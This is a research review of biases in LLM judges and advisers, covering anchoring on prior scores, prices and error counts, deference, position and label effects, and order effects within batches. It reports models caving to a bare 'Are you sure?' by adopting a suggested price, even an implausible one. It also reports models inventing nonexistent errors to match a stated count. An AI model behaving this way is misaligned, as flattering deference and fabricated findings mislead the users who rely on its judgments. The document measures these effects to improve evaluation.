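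As the researchers point out, the full block adds an attempt number and a different layout as well as the earlier score, so comparing it with the revision note doesn't isolate the effect of the score. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing task, the average grade was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full block. With the full block, the grade almost always began with a 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Both anchoring and a sensible use of evidence should produce a lower grade after a 1.0 than after a 3.9, so GPT-4.1 may have been reacting only to being told that the text had failed before. On a summarisation task, however, the earlier score did affect the grade, which rose by about 0.27 for each extra point.

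The prompt presented the random scores as genuine, so the judges had no way to detect that they were random. If the scores had been genuine, a text that had failed before would more likely be weak, and a somewhat lower grade would have been reasonable. The researchers therefore claim that the verdicts were not independent, not that the models knowingly followed random numbers.

They found a similar effect with labels on 441 samples from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had sorted the samples into three classes. On the 222 samples that an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the right label 21.6% of the time without any history, but 11.3% of the time when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. On the 219 samples that the classifier had got right, the researchers inserted a wrong label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

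These results measure only the harm from trusting the earlier label, because the label in the prompt was always wrong. In ordinary use it would often have been right, since the older classifier was correct on 49.7% of all the samples. GPT-4.1 without any history was correct on 48.8% (215 samples). The earlier label was therefore about as reliable as the judge's own verdict, and giving it some weight could have been justified.

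### Opening offers and suggested prices

A seller's opening offer is more informative than a random score, but the seller has a reason to exaggerate. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models negotiate over 161 items from a data set of online bargaining. In one condition they told the seller to open above its target price, and in another they also told the buyer about this tactic. They gave the buyer a score of 1 for paying its target price, 0 for paying an assumed maximum price, and a negative score for paying more than that.

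A high opening offer reduced the average score of Llama 3 buyers from 0.42 to −0.21, and of GPT-4o buyers from −0.04 to −0.41. Buyers warned about the tactic did better, but the four models tested this way recovered only 16% to 49% of the loss. Reasoning models did not consistently resist the tactic. As a buyer, OpenAI's o1 lost as much as GPT-4o without a warning and less with one. QwQ, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5, lost less than Qwen2.5 without a warning and nothing with one.

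Hard bargaining, rather than anchoring, could also explain these losses. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. When told to open high, the seller started at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. A buyer who values the apartment accurately, and whose valuation doesn't change, might still pay more to a seller who starts higher and concedes slowly. Knowing about the tactic would not remove that disadvantage. An experimenter could separate anchoring from hard bargaining by privately asking the buyer what the apartment is worth before and after the opening offer.

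A shift toward a suggested number is easier to interpret when a model is advising on a price, because an adviser has no opponent. In a July 2026 experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef collected more than 350,000 recommendations from two smaller commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Both models priced a premium T-shirt from a brief with its costs, target margin and competitors' prices. Without a suggested price, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT $56.97.

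Cohen and Hage-Youssef then added one sentence giving a suggested price and its source, which ranged from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey. They adjusted the plausible suggestions to each model's usual price. The table shows results averaged over seven sources. The "share" is the shift divided by the distance between the model's usual average price and the suggestion.

| Suggestion to Claude | Shift | Share | Suggestion to GPT | Shift | Share |
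|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | 2% | $10 | −$5.26 | 11% |
| $30 | −$4.35 | 13% | $26 | −$8.30 | 27% |
| $52 | −$5.38 | 46% | $47 | −$4.51 | 45% |
| $78 | +$6.41 | 45% | $70 | +$11.42 | 88% |
| $100 | +$5.40 | 15% | $90 | +$17.76 | 54% |
| $160 | +$5.20 | 5% | $160 | +$12.74 | 12% |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | under 0.1% | $1,000 | +$5.55 | 0.6% |

Both models gave less weight to suggestions that were harder to reconcile with the brief, as a sensible adviser would. This doesn't rule out anchoring, because the effect in humans also levels off when anchors become unrealistic, according to research reviewed by Lieder and colleagues. GPT's response to the absurd suggestions is harder to defend. The brief put the cost of a shirt at $12 and the price of luxury shirts at no more than $180, so a suggestion of $1,000 was no good reason to raise the price by $5.55.

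A model that weighs evidence should also take a suggestion's source into account. Claude did so partly. A suggestion of $78 raised its average price by $5.17 when it came from an intern and by $8.46 when it came from McKinsey, but an unnamed "previous analysis" raised it just as much as McKinsey did. A suggestion of $70 raised GPT's price by roughly $11 whatever the source.

When an intern suggested $58, GPT's average recommendation rose from $56.97 to about $63, well past the suggestion. This result fits neither anchoring nor the use of evidence. Showing a pull toward a suggested number therefore requires checking the direction and distance of the change, not just whether the recommendation changed.

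Cohen and Hage-Youssef also made the brief vaguer or removed some of the financial information. If this made the models less certain, they should have relied more on outside suggestions. The average shifts changed only modestly, but the prices that the models recommended without a suggestion did not become much more variable, so the poorer briefs may not have made them less certain. The experiment covers just one product. A third model, Gemini 3 Flash, had shown little systematic response to the suggestions, but Cohen and Hage-Youssef dropped it after initial tests because its answers were unreliable.

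### Stated error counts

A prompt can also present a number as a fact. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (July 2026) asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages, each with three to seven marked errors. In one prompt, Yang asked only whether the text had errors. In others, Yang told the model to find the errors and stated that there were "exactly" a certain number, which was correct, two too high or two too low.

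The two false counts were four errors apart. The four GPT and Claude models reported 3.28 to 3.74 more errors when given the high count than when given the low one, which is 82% to 94% of the difference. The two Gemini models reported only 0.14 to 0.21 more. But they also reported too few errors under every prompt, so their small increase may reflect a general tendency to underreport errors.

A model has little reason to doubt a user who says that a passage has exactly six errors, so some movement toward six is reasonable. But the count doesn't show where the errors are, and even a correct count wouldn't justify inventing them. On a passage with four marked errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no count. When told there were six, it repeated that correction and added five unsupported ones, including four about spaces that were not in the text.

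Suggesting a false count sometimes made the reported total more accurate. Without a suggested count, GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 errors too many on average. When the suggested count was two too high, it always reported exactly that number, so it was off by only two. Its corrections did not improve, and their score for matching the marked errors fell from 0.201 to 0.170.

Following a suggested number is a serious problem for tests that score a model only by how many errors it reports. In a follow-up on 83 passages, Yang compared prompts that gave no error count with prompts that gave the correct count. The correct count raised the average score for the number of errors by 0.22, but the score for the corrections by only 0.04. Yang says the response resembles anchoring, but notes that copying the number in the prompt or obeying an instruction would produce the same result.

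### Anchoring and deference

Deference means giving way to somebody because of who they are or because they insist, as when a model withdraws a correct answer because the user objects. It doesn't require a number, whereas anchoring can occur with a number that nobody suggested. The two are hard to tell apart when a person suggests a number, and either can be reasonable if that person is well informed.

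Timing helps to distinguish bias from reasonable use of a suggestion. In another part of their experiment, Cohen and Hage-Youssef let the model recommend a price first, then asked "Are you sure?" and gave a suggested price and its source. Claude adopted a suggestion of $78 exactly in 15% of runs when it came before the recommendation, and in 97.5% when it came afterward as a challenge. Even when the challenge came from an intern, Claude adopted the suggestion in 95% of conversations.

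The suggestion contained the same information in both cases, so its value as evidence about the shirt cannot explain the difference. The challenge does imply that the user is dissatisfied, which might be a good reason to check the calculation, but it is not a good reason to adopt the intern's exact figure. Claude ended at the implausible price of $160 in 12.6% of conversations after one challenge and in 83.4% after up to five, although the later messages only repeated the suggestion more forcefully. GPT never moved to $160, so this kind of deference varies greatly between models.

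Lou and Sun's experiment in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* is a harder case. They took 62 questions from Play the Future, a game in which people predict things like temperatures and share prices. Each prompt included a first hint, usually a relevant fact such as last week's value. In the test conditions, they added a low or high second hint and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for an estimate 30 times each.

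Some of the second hints were facts. For a question about Tesla's share price, they were the previous Tuesday's low of $326.00 and high of $343.55. GPT-4o's average estimates differed by $3.86, or 22% of the $17.55 gap between the hints. On 12 other questions, the second hint was another player's forecast, such as "Tom from PTF's prediction: 60°F". GPT-4o followed these forecasts much more closely, and on eight of the 12 questions its estimates moved by at least 88% of the difference between the two forecasts.

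Lou and Sun call these forecasts expert opinions and conclude that models are especially easy to influence with them. But the example gives only Tom's name and the game, with no evidence that he forecasts well. On one question with forecasts 16 units apart, GPT-4o's average answers differed by 15.33, a weight of about 0.96. By the formula used for the essay, that weight would be right only if the player's typical error were about a fifth of the model's own. At least one of the two forecasts must also have been wrong by 8 units or more. It is reasonable to give an unknown player's forecast some weight, but not to adopt it almost completely, and this effect largely persisted despite an instruction to ignore the forecast.

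It is still unclear whether this was deference or anchoring, because the forecasts and the factual hints came with different questions and also differed in content. A forecast directly answers the question, while last Tuesday's low is only related to it. A model that copied any number presented as an answer would therefore follow Tom's forecast more closely than the share price, even if it gave no weight to expertise.

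A cleaner test would keep the question and the 60°F fixed and attribute the number to Tom, to a forecaster with a stated record of accuracy, or to a random-number generator. An equal shift in the estimate in all three cases would suggest anchoring. If the estimate moved further for Tom than for the generator, the source mattered. That shift would be justified only if it was no larger than Tom's accuracy warranted, which the experimenter could check against his past forecasts.

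## Position and order effects when a model compares several items

The order of two texts in a prompt normally has no bearing on which is better, unless somebody has already sorted them by merit. If an experimenter sets the order at random and the judge still favours one position, the preference is a bias. Order effects are therefore easier to recognise as biases than shifts toward a suggested number, since even an unknown player's forecast can be informative. Measuring the size of an order effect is harder, because moving a text can also change its label and neighbours, and because verdicts also vary at random.

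### Pairs, lists and options

In pairwise judging, the prompt contains a question and two answers, usually under headings such as "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The judge names the better answer or, if the prompt allows it, declares a tie. The answers can appear in only two orders, so an experimenter can easily test both.

In list ranking, the judge sorts several texts by quality or picks the best one. Five essays can appear in 120 orders, which is usually too many to test. An experimenter can instead rotate the list, moving the first essay to the end each time, so that every essay occupies every place once in five rounds. But rotation doesn't change the neighbours much. If a brilliant essay comes just before a middling one in the original list, it does so in four of the five rounds, and contrast can still affect the judgment. Five more rounds with the list reversed would put a different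 essay before the middling one.

In multiple choice, the model selects from a fixed set of options, usually by giving a letter. An exam question with four answers has this form, and so does a rubric that describes five possible scores. Every option has a position and a label, and the labels normally follow the order of the positions, so the first option is nearly always "A" or "1".

### The swap test

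In a swap test, the judge compares the same pair of texts twice, with the order reversed the second time. Researchers measure how often the same text wins both times. When the winner changes, the judge has picked either the first position both times or the second position both times. Researchers also compare how often each of these happens, and a large imbalance indicates position bias.

Suppose a judge slightly prefers our essay to a rival. In log-odds, the essay's advantage in quality is 0.2, and the judge gives whichever text comes first a bonus of 0.8:

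log-odds of winning when shown first = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, a probability of 73%

log-odds of winning when shown second = 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, a probability of 35%

Without the bonus, the essay would win 55% of the time in either place.

An experimenter who knows both log-odds can calculate the quality advantage (0.2) as half their sum and the bonus (0.8) as half their difference. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that judging in both orders makes this separation possible, provided the preference for a place is the judge's only bias. A single order is not enough, because a log-odds of 1.0 could equally come from a much better essay and a judge with no preference for either place.

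Most experiments record verdicts rather than probabilities, and then the two measures can give very different impressions. If the judge draws each verdict at random according to these probabilities, the expected results are:

| Judge | Same text wins both times | First place wins both times | Second place wins both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a first-place bonus of 0.8 | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| With no bonus | 50% | 25% | 25% |

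The unbiased judge changes its verdict on half of such pairs because the texts are so close, so its survival rate is only slightly better than the biased judge's. The last two columns show the bias clearly. The biased judge picks the text in first place nearly five times as often as the one in second, while the unbiased judge picks each equally often.

Researchers can remove most of the random variation by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model always choose the most probable token. The biased judge would then change its verdict on every such pair, while the unbiased judge would never do so. This makes the bias easy to detect but exaggerates its size, as recording only the top rating does.

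### What the early studies found

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's verdict can depend heavily on the order of the answers it compares. With ChatGPT as the judge, the researchers could make Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions by choosing where Vicuna's answers appeared.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran a swap test in the paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of chat questions still widely used for testing judges. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so the two answers were similar in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, on 24%. When a verdict changed with the order, it usually favored whichever answer came first. These rates of agreement are probably lower than they would be on ordinary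 pairs, which are less closely matched.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 15 judges in *Judging the Judges*. They found that position bias depended on the judge, the task and especially the gap in quality between the two answers, and was largest when the answers were about equally good. A difference in length had no comparable influence. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that 25% to 50% of verdicts across the judges in this early work changed when the two answers swapped positions.

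### Is it the place or the label?

When a text moves from first to second place in an ordinary swap test, its label usually changes from "A" to "B". A judge that tends to choose the label "A" would therefore appear to favour the first place. Distinguishing this label bias from position bias requires a different test.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models on three sets of multiple-choice questions and found that moving the correct answer to another option could change the results considerably. They traced most of the effect to the option letters, because models gave certain letters a higher probability regardless of content. The bias shrank markedly when the researchers removed the letters and had the models answer with the text of an option. Position also had some influence, but its direction was irregular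 and depended on the model and the task.

Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, varied place and label separately. They tested Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, three "typed decision models" that return a choice and its probabilities directly instead of writing an answer. Each model compared 1,500 pairs of jokes and other short texts for humour, 1,500 pairs of answers for helpfulness and 1,500 pairs of summaries for quality. Every pair appeared in four versions, so that a given text came first as A, first as B, second as A and second as B. If P(first, A) is the probability that the text wins when it comes first with the label A, and so on, then

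first-place effect = ½ [P(first, A) + P(first, B) − P(second, A) − P(second, B)]

label-B effect = ½ [P(first, B) + P(second, B) − P(first, A) − P(second, A)]

An ordinary swap test compares only "first, A" with "second, B". The last column of the table gives the difference between these two versions, which by these formulas is the first-place effect minus the label-B effect. All figures are in percentage points, and a positive difference means that the first text, labelled A, gains.

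| Task and model | First-place effect | Label-B effect | Ordinary swap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, Jev | −2.3 | +3.9 | −6.2 |
| Humour, Clef Flash | 0.0 | −8.6 | +8.6 |
| Humour, Perplexity Decider | +4.6 | −1.5 | +6.1 |
| Helpfulness, Jev | −2.3 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Clef Flash | −0.1 | −4.7 | +4.6 |
| Helpfulness, Perplexity Decider | −4.4 | −0.4 | −4.0 |
| Summaries, Jev | −6.1 | −0.5 | −5.6 |
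| Summaries, Clef Flash | 0.0 | +8.2 | −8.2 |
| Summaries, Perplexity Decider | −0.4 | −1.4 | +1.0 |

Clef Flash has almost no position bias, but it prefers the label A for jokes and the label B for summaries. In an ordinary swap test, these label preferences would look like a strong position bias towards the first joke and the second summary. On the helpfulness task, Jev prefers both the second place and the label A. These preferences almost cancel, so an ordinary swap test would miss both.

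These shifts also changed the models' choices. Clef Flash selected summaries 13.3 points more often when they were labelled B. This effect was far larger than the shift in probability because many of its decisions were close. Repeating an identical request changed only 2.65% of its choices on that task, so random variation cannot account for the effect. Replacing letters with numbers doesn't necessarily help. Jev favoured the label "2" on all three tasks, by 7.4 points on humour.

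Agrawal and Mamidi did not run conventional LLM judges under the same conditions, so the sizes in the table may not apply to those judges. The confounding still applies, because it comes from the design of the swap test. Most of the results below combine place and label in this way, so a "position" effect in them may come from either or both.

### Current judges

Zhang and colleagues ran a swap test on three judges, using pairs of news summaries from SummEval, a data set with human ratings. They set the temperature to 0 and allowed ties. The table covers only the pairs on which the verdict changed. The last column shows changes that fit neither pattern, probably because one of the two verdicts was a tie.

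| Judge | Verdict changed | First place won both times | Second place won both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Another of their analyses of this data set covers 1,000 pairs. If the table covers the same pairs, Haiku changed its verdict on about 90% of them. The fitted advantage of being shown second is about 4.7 in log-odds for Haiku and 1.1 for GPT-4o-mini. Ignoring ties, if two summaries were equally good, the second would win 99% of the time with Haiku as the judge and 76% of the time with GPT-4o-mini.

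DeepSeek-V4-Flash likely has a small preference for the second place too. Its raw counts split 68 to 38, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the pairs were independent. But Zhang and colleagues describe the model as effectively neutral, because the plausible range for its bonus includes zero.

Haiku's bias was much smaller in the experiments by Norman and colleagues, who tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. The judges compared 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench in both orders, again at temperature 0. The measure of bias is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts in favour of the answer in position A:

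position bias = |P(A wins) − 0.5|

Haiku's value was 0.041. The biased judge in the worked example, which favours the first place by 0.8 in log-odds, would have a value of 0.19. The same model can evidently have an overwhelming preference for one place on one task and a mild one on another. The two studies used different texts and prompts, so their results don't show which of these mattered.

Several of the strongest models had almost no overall preference. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.015 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.038. But GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, well above the much cheaper GPT-5.4-mini (0.013) and the older GPT-4o (0.045). Qwen 3 8B (0.192) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125) scored highest.

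Norman and colleagues conclude that frontier and reasoning models are systematically less biased, but the averages support this only weakly. The ten models in their newest group average 0.036 and the other eleven average 0.062, but the second average falls to 0.040 without Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers had also predicted that three reasoning models would all score below 0.05, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

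Repeating the same comparison in the same order would not have exposed the two most biased judges, because both gave nearly identical verdicts each time. Their reliability was above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but a judge that always picked the first answer would score 1.

A judge can score low on Norman and colleagues' measure and still change its verdicts when the order is swapped. If it favours the first position in half of the pairs and the second in the other half, the overall share stays at 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.008 on this measure on MT-Bench. *WARP* (2026), a study of a retrieval system for population opinions, recorded a tie whenever a judge's verdicts in the two orders disagreed, and 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons ended as ties. DeepSeek v3.2's tie rate was 63% in one setting and 71% in another. *WARP* treats a higher tie rate as a sign of stronger position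 bias, but close pairs and genuine ties would also raise it, and the rate doesn't show which position gained.

Proofs are better suited to measuring the harm because one answer is definitely right. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 pairs, each with a correct mathematical proof and a flawed one. Proof-checking software confirmed that the flawed proofs failed for four of the five kinds of flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% of the time when it came second. It was right in both orders on 59.8% of pairs. If these figures come from the same runs, the model was right only when the correct proof came first on about 25% of pairs, only when the correct proof came second on about 10%, and in neither order on about 5%.

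Some of these changes must be random, because Ulusan and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, but chance alone would not produce a 25 to 10 split in favour of the first proof. Testing only one order can also greatly overstate a judge's accuracy. Opus would score 85% if the correct proof were always listed first, although it picked the right proof in both orders on only about 60% of pairs. GPT-4o favoured the second proof and was right in both orders on just 23.1% of pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing at random for each verdict.

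### When A may not mean first

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini favours the first answer, which contradicts the result in *BayesJudge*. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair, at temperature 1.0. The first answer won most of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 21 of the 29 pairs (72%), and a split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. It won most of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on 17 pairs (59%), which is consistent with no preference.

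However, Yagubyan also reports shuffling the order of the answers between trials. If "A" meant the first place, a judge that firmly preferred one answer would have chosen A in about half of the trials. But on the median pair, only 4% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed from the majority. Either the shuffling did not work as described, or "A" refers to a particular answer wherever it appeared. In the second case, the 72% may only show that GPT-4o-mini preferred one set of answers. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that GPT-4o-mini favours the first place, though it is useful evidence of how much verdicts vary between runs.

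### Tests that found little or no order effect

*AgentLens* (2026) describes a swap test on side-by-side reviews of coding agents, which are systems that write and edit software. The judge gives a score for the difference between two agents, and the researchers split it into two parts:

stable difference = [score(X first) − score(Y first)] / 2

order residual = [score(X first) + score(Y first)] / 2

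Suppose a positive score favours the agent listed first, and the judge gives +5 with X first and −3 with Y first. The judge favours X both times, by an average of 4, and being listed first adds 1. The researchers found that order effects were secondary in two such checks, but noted that this doesn't prove there were none. Both checks used totals, so opposite shifts on individual reviews could have cancelled out.

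*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) includes a control experiment with the judges that had shown the largest order effects on texts with citation-like formatting. These judges received two copies of the same plain text and declared a tie every time. The paper concludes that position bias does not emerge until one text has the formatting. That conclusion is too strong, because identical texts are an unusually easy case. A judge only has to detect that they are the same, and the prompt offers a tie as the obvious answer. Two plain texts with different wording but equal quality would be a better control.

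### Order inside the instructions

Even when a judge grades a single essay, a rubric that describes each score gives it a list of options, as Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*. They tested six open-weight judges on four data sets with a five-point rubric, listing the scores in ten orders. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time, whether it tended to give high or low scores.

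On SummEval, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B leaned the other way, choosing the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. On a rubric that runs from 1 to 5, GPT-OSS-20B's preference would push grades down and Gemma-3-27B's would push them up. Each of these two preferences kept its direction on all four data sets. The direction could change for a less biased judge. Gemma-3-12B, for example, favoured the last position on a set of stories and the first on a set of chat answers.

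For most of the judges, the bias was weakest with three or five score options and stronger with two or nine. Gemma-3-27B's bias roughly doubled when the scale went from five points to nine.

Xu and colleagues found another order effect when the judge scored several criteria in one reply. Moving a criterion such as coherence up or down the list changed its score significantly in 58 of 60 tests. The average gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions was 0.2 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and the data set, and the largest was 0.8. The judge scores the criteria in the listed order, so it has already written the earlier scores when it reaches a later criterion. Those earlier scores may be part of the cause, which would make this partly a serial effect.

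Xu and colleagues tested whether the order of score options could change a ranking by comparing scores from the usual order with average scores from ten different orders. The top-scoring answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias probably doesn't explain all of these changes. At temperature 0, repeating the usual order mostly gives the same whole number, so two of the four answers will often tie for first place, while averages over different orders rarely tie. How the researchers break ties can therefore decide whether the winner changes. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, which showed hardly any position bias, the winner changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

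The order of questions in a survey can have a similar effect. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) measured how hateful 70 social media comments were by asking nine models ten questions about each comment. The questions normally run from mild matters such as sentiment to severe ones such as calls for genocide. The researchers then reversed the order and estimated each model's strictness, or reluctance to choose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers, in both versions.

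Most of the models became stricter when the severe questions came first, but the change was statistically significant only for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. These four also had the lowest scores on a general index of ability. Their odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.31 (MiniMax) to 1.84 (GPT-OSS 120B). For GPT-OSS 120B, a 50% chance of choosing "strongly agree" over "agree" would fall to 35%.

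The reversal had no significant effect on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment could have missed a small effect, since it used 70 comments and one set of answers per comment. As with the list of criteria, the models gave all their answers in one reply, so a "no" to the question about genocide may have influenced their answers to the milder questions that followed.

### Close calls and favoured places

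Shi and colleagues found that position matters most when two answers are about equally good. Even a judge that gives the first answer a fixed bonus would show this pattern, for the same reason that confident models shift less toward an anchor. With the bonus of 0.8 from the worked example, a text with a quality advantage of 0.2 sees its chance of winning fall by 38 percentage points when it moves from first to second place. With an advantage of 2, the chance falls from 94% to 77%, and with an advantage of 4, only from 99% to 96%. A larger effect on close calls therefore doesn't prove that a judge relies more on position when it is unsure.

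This also complicates comparisons between judges. A judge that distinguishes good answers from bad ones more sharply will have fewer close calls, so it will look less biased even if its bonus for the first position is unchanged. This may explain some of the low values for frontier models. Researchers could check by comparing the judges' bonuses in log-odds, or by comparing judges on pairs that are equally hard for each judge.

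Multiple-choice exams show a similar difference between strong and weak models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), researchers shuffled the answer options on an American law school admission test. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which answered about 98% of the questions correctly, changed their result on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions, while small models changed theirs on 25% to 30%. Each of the eight models kept about the same overall accuracy, because gains and losses balanced.

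This balance, which the researchers take as evidence that the small models were answering at random, could also come from a preference for one position. A model that tends to choose the first option loses a mark when the correct answer moves out of first position and gains one when it moves there. If correct answers are spread evenly across positions before and after shuffling, total accuracy barely changes. Counting how often the model chose each position, as Xu and colleagues did with rubrics, would have distinguished the two explanations.

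How close two items are in quality can explain the size of an order effect, but not its direction. In the early studies, judges usually favoured the first answer, but current models show no consistent direction. Claude Opus 4.5 favours the first of two proofs and Claude Haiku 4.5 the second of two summaries, so even models from one developer can differ. Whether the cause lies in training or in how models weigh earlier and later parts of a prompt is a separate question.

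The direction of the bias can also change within a single model, so it is risky to measure it once and subtract it everywhere. Perplexity Decider scored the first text 4.6 points too high on humour and 4.4 points too low on helpfulness. Subtracting the 4.6 points measured on humour from the first text's helpfulness score would leave that score about 9 points too low.

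## Ratings that shift with the items rated before

When an LLM judge grades one essay per prompt, no earlier essay can affect the grade. Many users instead put several items in one prompt, or work through them in one conversation, to pay for the instructions only once. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that Pipal and colleagues (2026) found that annotating 25 to 100 texts per prompt cut token costs by more than 80% and lost less than 2 points of accuracy for most current models.

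Suppose a language model grades a batch of essays in one session, and a middling essay comes tenth. The quality of the first nine essays may set a standard for it. The nine grades the model has already given may also influence the next one, whatever the essays were like. The model may also grade differently in a long session than it would with a single essay, even if the earlier essays and grades were balanced. An ordinary batch mixes these influences, because good essays usually get good grades.

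### Threshold priming

Scholer and colleagues found in 2013 that people who judge how well documents answer a query tend to rate a document higher if they have just seen poor ones. Researchers who study search engines call this effect threshold priming. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested four language models of the time for the same effect.

Chen and colleagues used ten queries, such as "how long is life cycle of flea", and passages that people had already rated for relevance from 0 to 3. In each trial, they drew several passages rated 2 and put them at the end of two batches. One batch began with passages rated 3, the other with passages rated 0. The model scored each batch in a single answer. The researchers ran 20 trials per query at temperature 0.

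The table shows results for four opening passages followed by four test passages. The scores are averages over the ten queries, calculated from the published results for each query. The last column counts the queries on which the test passages scored significantly lower after highly relevant passages.

| Model | Score after highly relevant passages | Score after irrelevant passages | Queries showing contrast |
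|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4 | 1.08 | 1.67 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 8 of 10 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 8 of 10 |

This is a large contrast effect for a four-point scale. On the flea query, GPT-4 gave the same passages an average of 1.74 after irrelevant ones and 0.88 after highly relevant ones. On one query, about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, none of the models showed significant contrast, and GPT-4 scored the test passages slightly higher after the highly relevant ones.

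In longer batches, Llama-2-70B no longer showed contrast on average, though the other three models still did. With four opening passages and eight test passages, it showed no significant overall difference. With eight of each, it scored the test passages significantly higher after highly relevant openings on five queries, which is assimilation, and lower on two. The overall difference in that setup was only about 0.05 points and barely significant (p = 0.049).

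Chen and colleagues suggest that the reversal resembles anchoring, since people sometimes rate a second document higher when the first was highly relevant. Their design cannot test this, because the model had already scored the opening passages when it reached the test passages. Either the text of a superb passage or the "3" the model had given it could have caused the shift.

### Thirty proposals in 200 orders

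Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, studied three more recent judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each judge assessed 200 batches of research proposals. Every batch contained the same 30 proposals in a new random order, and the judge accepted or rejected them one after another. All three judges saw the same 200 orders, and each gave 6,000 verdicts.

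Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came just after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came just after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

Part of this gap would appear even if Gemini's earlier verdicts had no effect on its later ones, because each proposal occurs only once per batch. For example, a judge might always accept the same 20 proposals and reject the other ten. After it accepts one, 19 of the other 29 proposals are acceptable, so the chance that it accepts the next is 65.5%. After it rejects one, 20 of the other 29 are acceptable, and the chance is 69.0%. This difference of 1/29, or 3.4 points, looks exactly like a contrast effect.

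For a judge whose verdicts vary at random but don't influence each other, the same reasoning gives

gap from the design = s² / [29 × p(1 − p)]

where p is the average acceptance rate and s² is the variance of the acceptance rates of the individual proposals. The gap is 1/29 if each proposal always gets the same verdict, and zero if all proposals have the same chance. Gemini's gap is larger than this maximum even at the low end of its interval, so the design cannot be the whole explanation.

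Li and Ding separate the possible causes with a statistical model. In its simplest version,

log-odds of acceptance = quality of the proposal + β × previous verdict + γ × first position + batch effect

The quality term gives each of the 30 proposals its own value, so the model compares a proposal's chances after an acceptance with the same proposal's chances after a rejection, not with those of whichever proposals came next. This accounts for the gap the design produces.

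The next term is the serial effect, which codes the previous verdict as 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. Its coefficient, β, is −0.529 for Gemini. A proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance after a rejection (log-odds of 0) would have a 37% chance after an acceptance (log-odds of −0.529). A proposal with a 95% chance after a rejection would fall only to 92%. The overall gap can therefore be small when many cases are easy, even if the shift on close calls is large.

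The first proposal in a batch needs a separate term because no verdict comes before it. Li and Ding found no clear first-position effect in Gemini but a strong one in Haiku (γ = +1.879). A proposal that Haiku would accept 50% of the time after a run of rejections would have an 87% chance of acceptance if it came first.

The batch effect allows the judge to be stricter in some batches than in others. In a lenient batch, acceptances are common, so one often follows another. Without this term, that similarity within batches would hide some of the contrast between neighbouring verdicts. The standard deviation of the batch effect is about 0.67 for Gemini, 0.65 for Haiku and 1.08 for GPT-5.4-mini. For GPT-5.4-mini, a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance in an average batch has about a 25% chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter.

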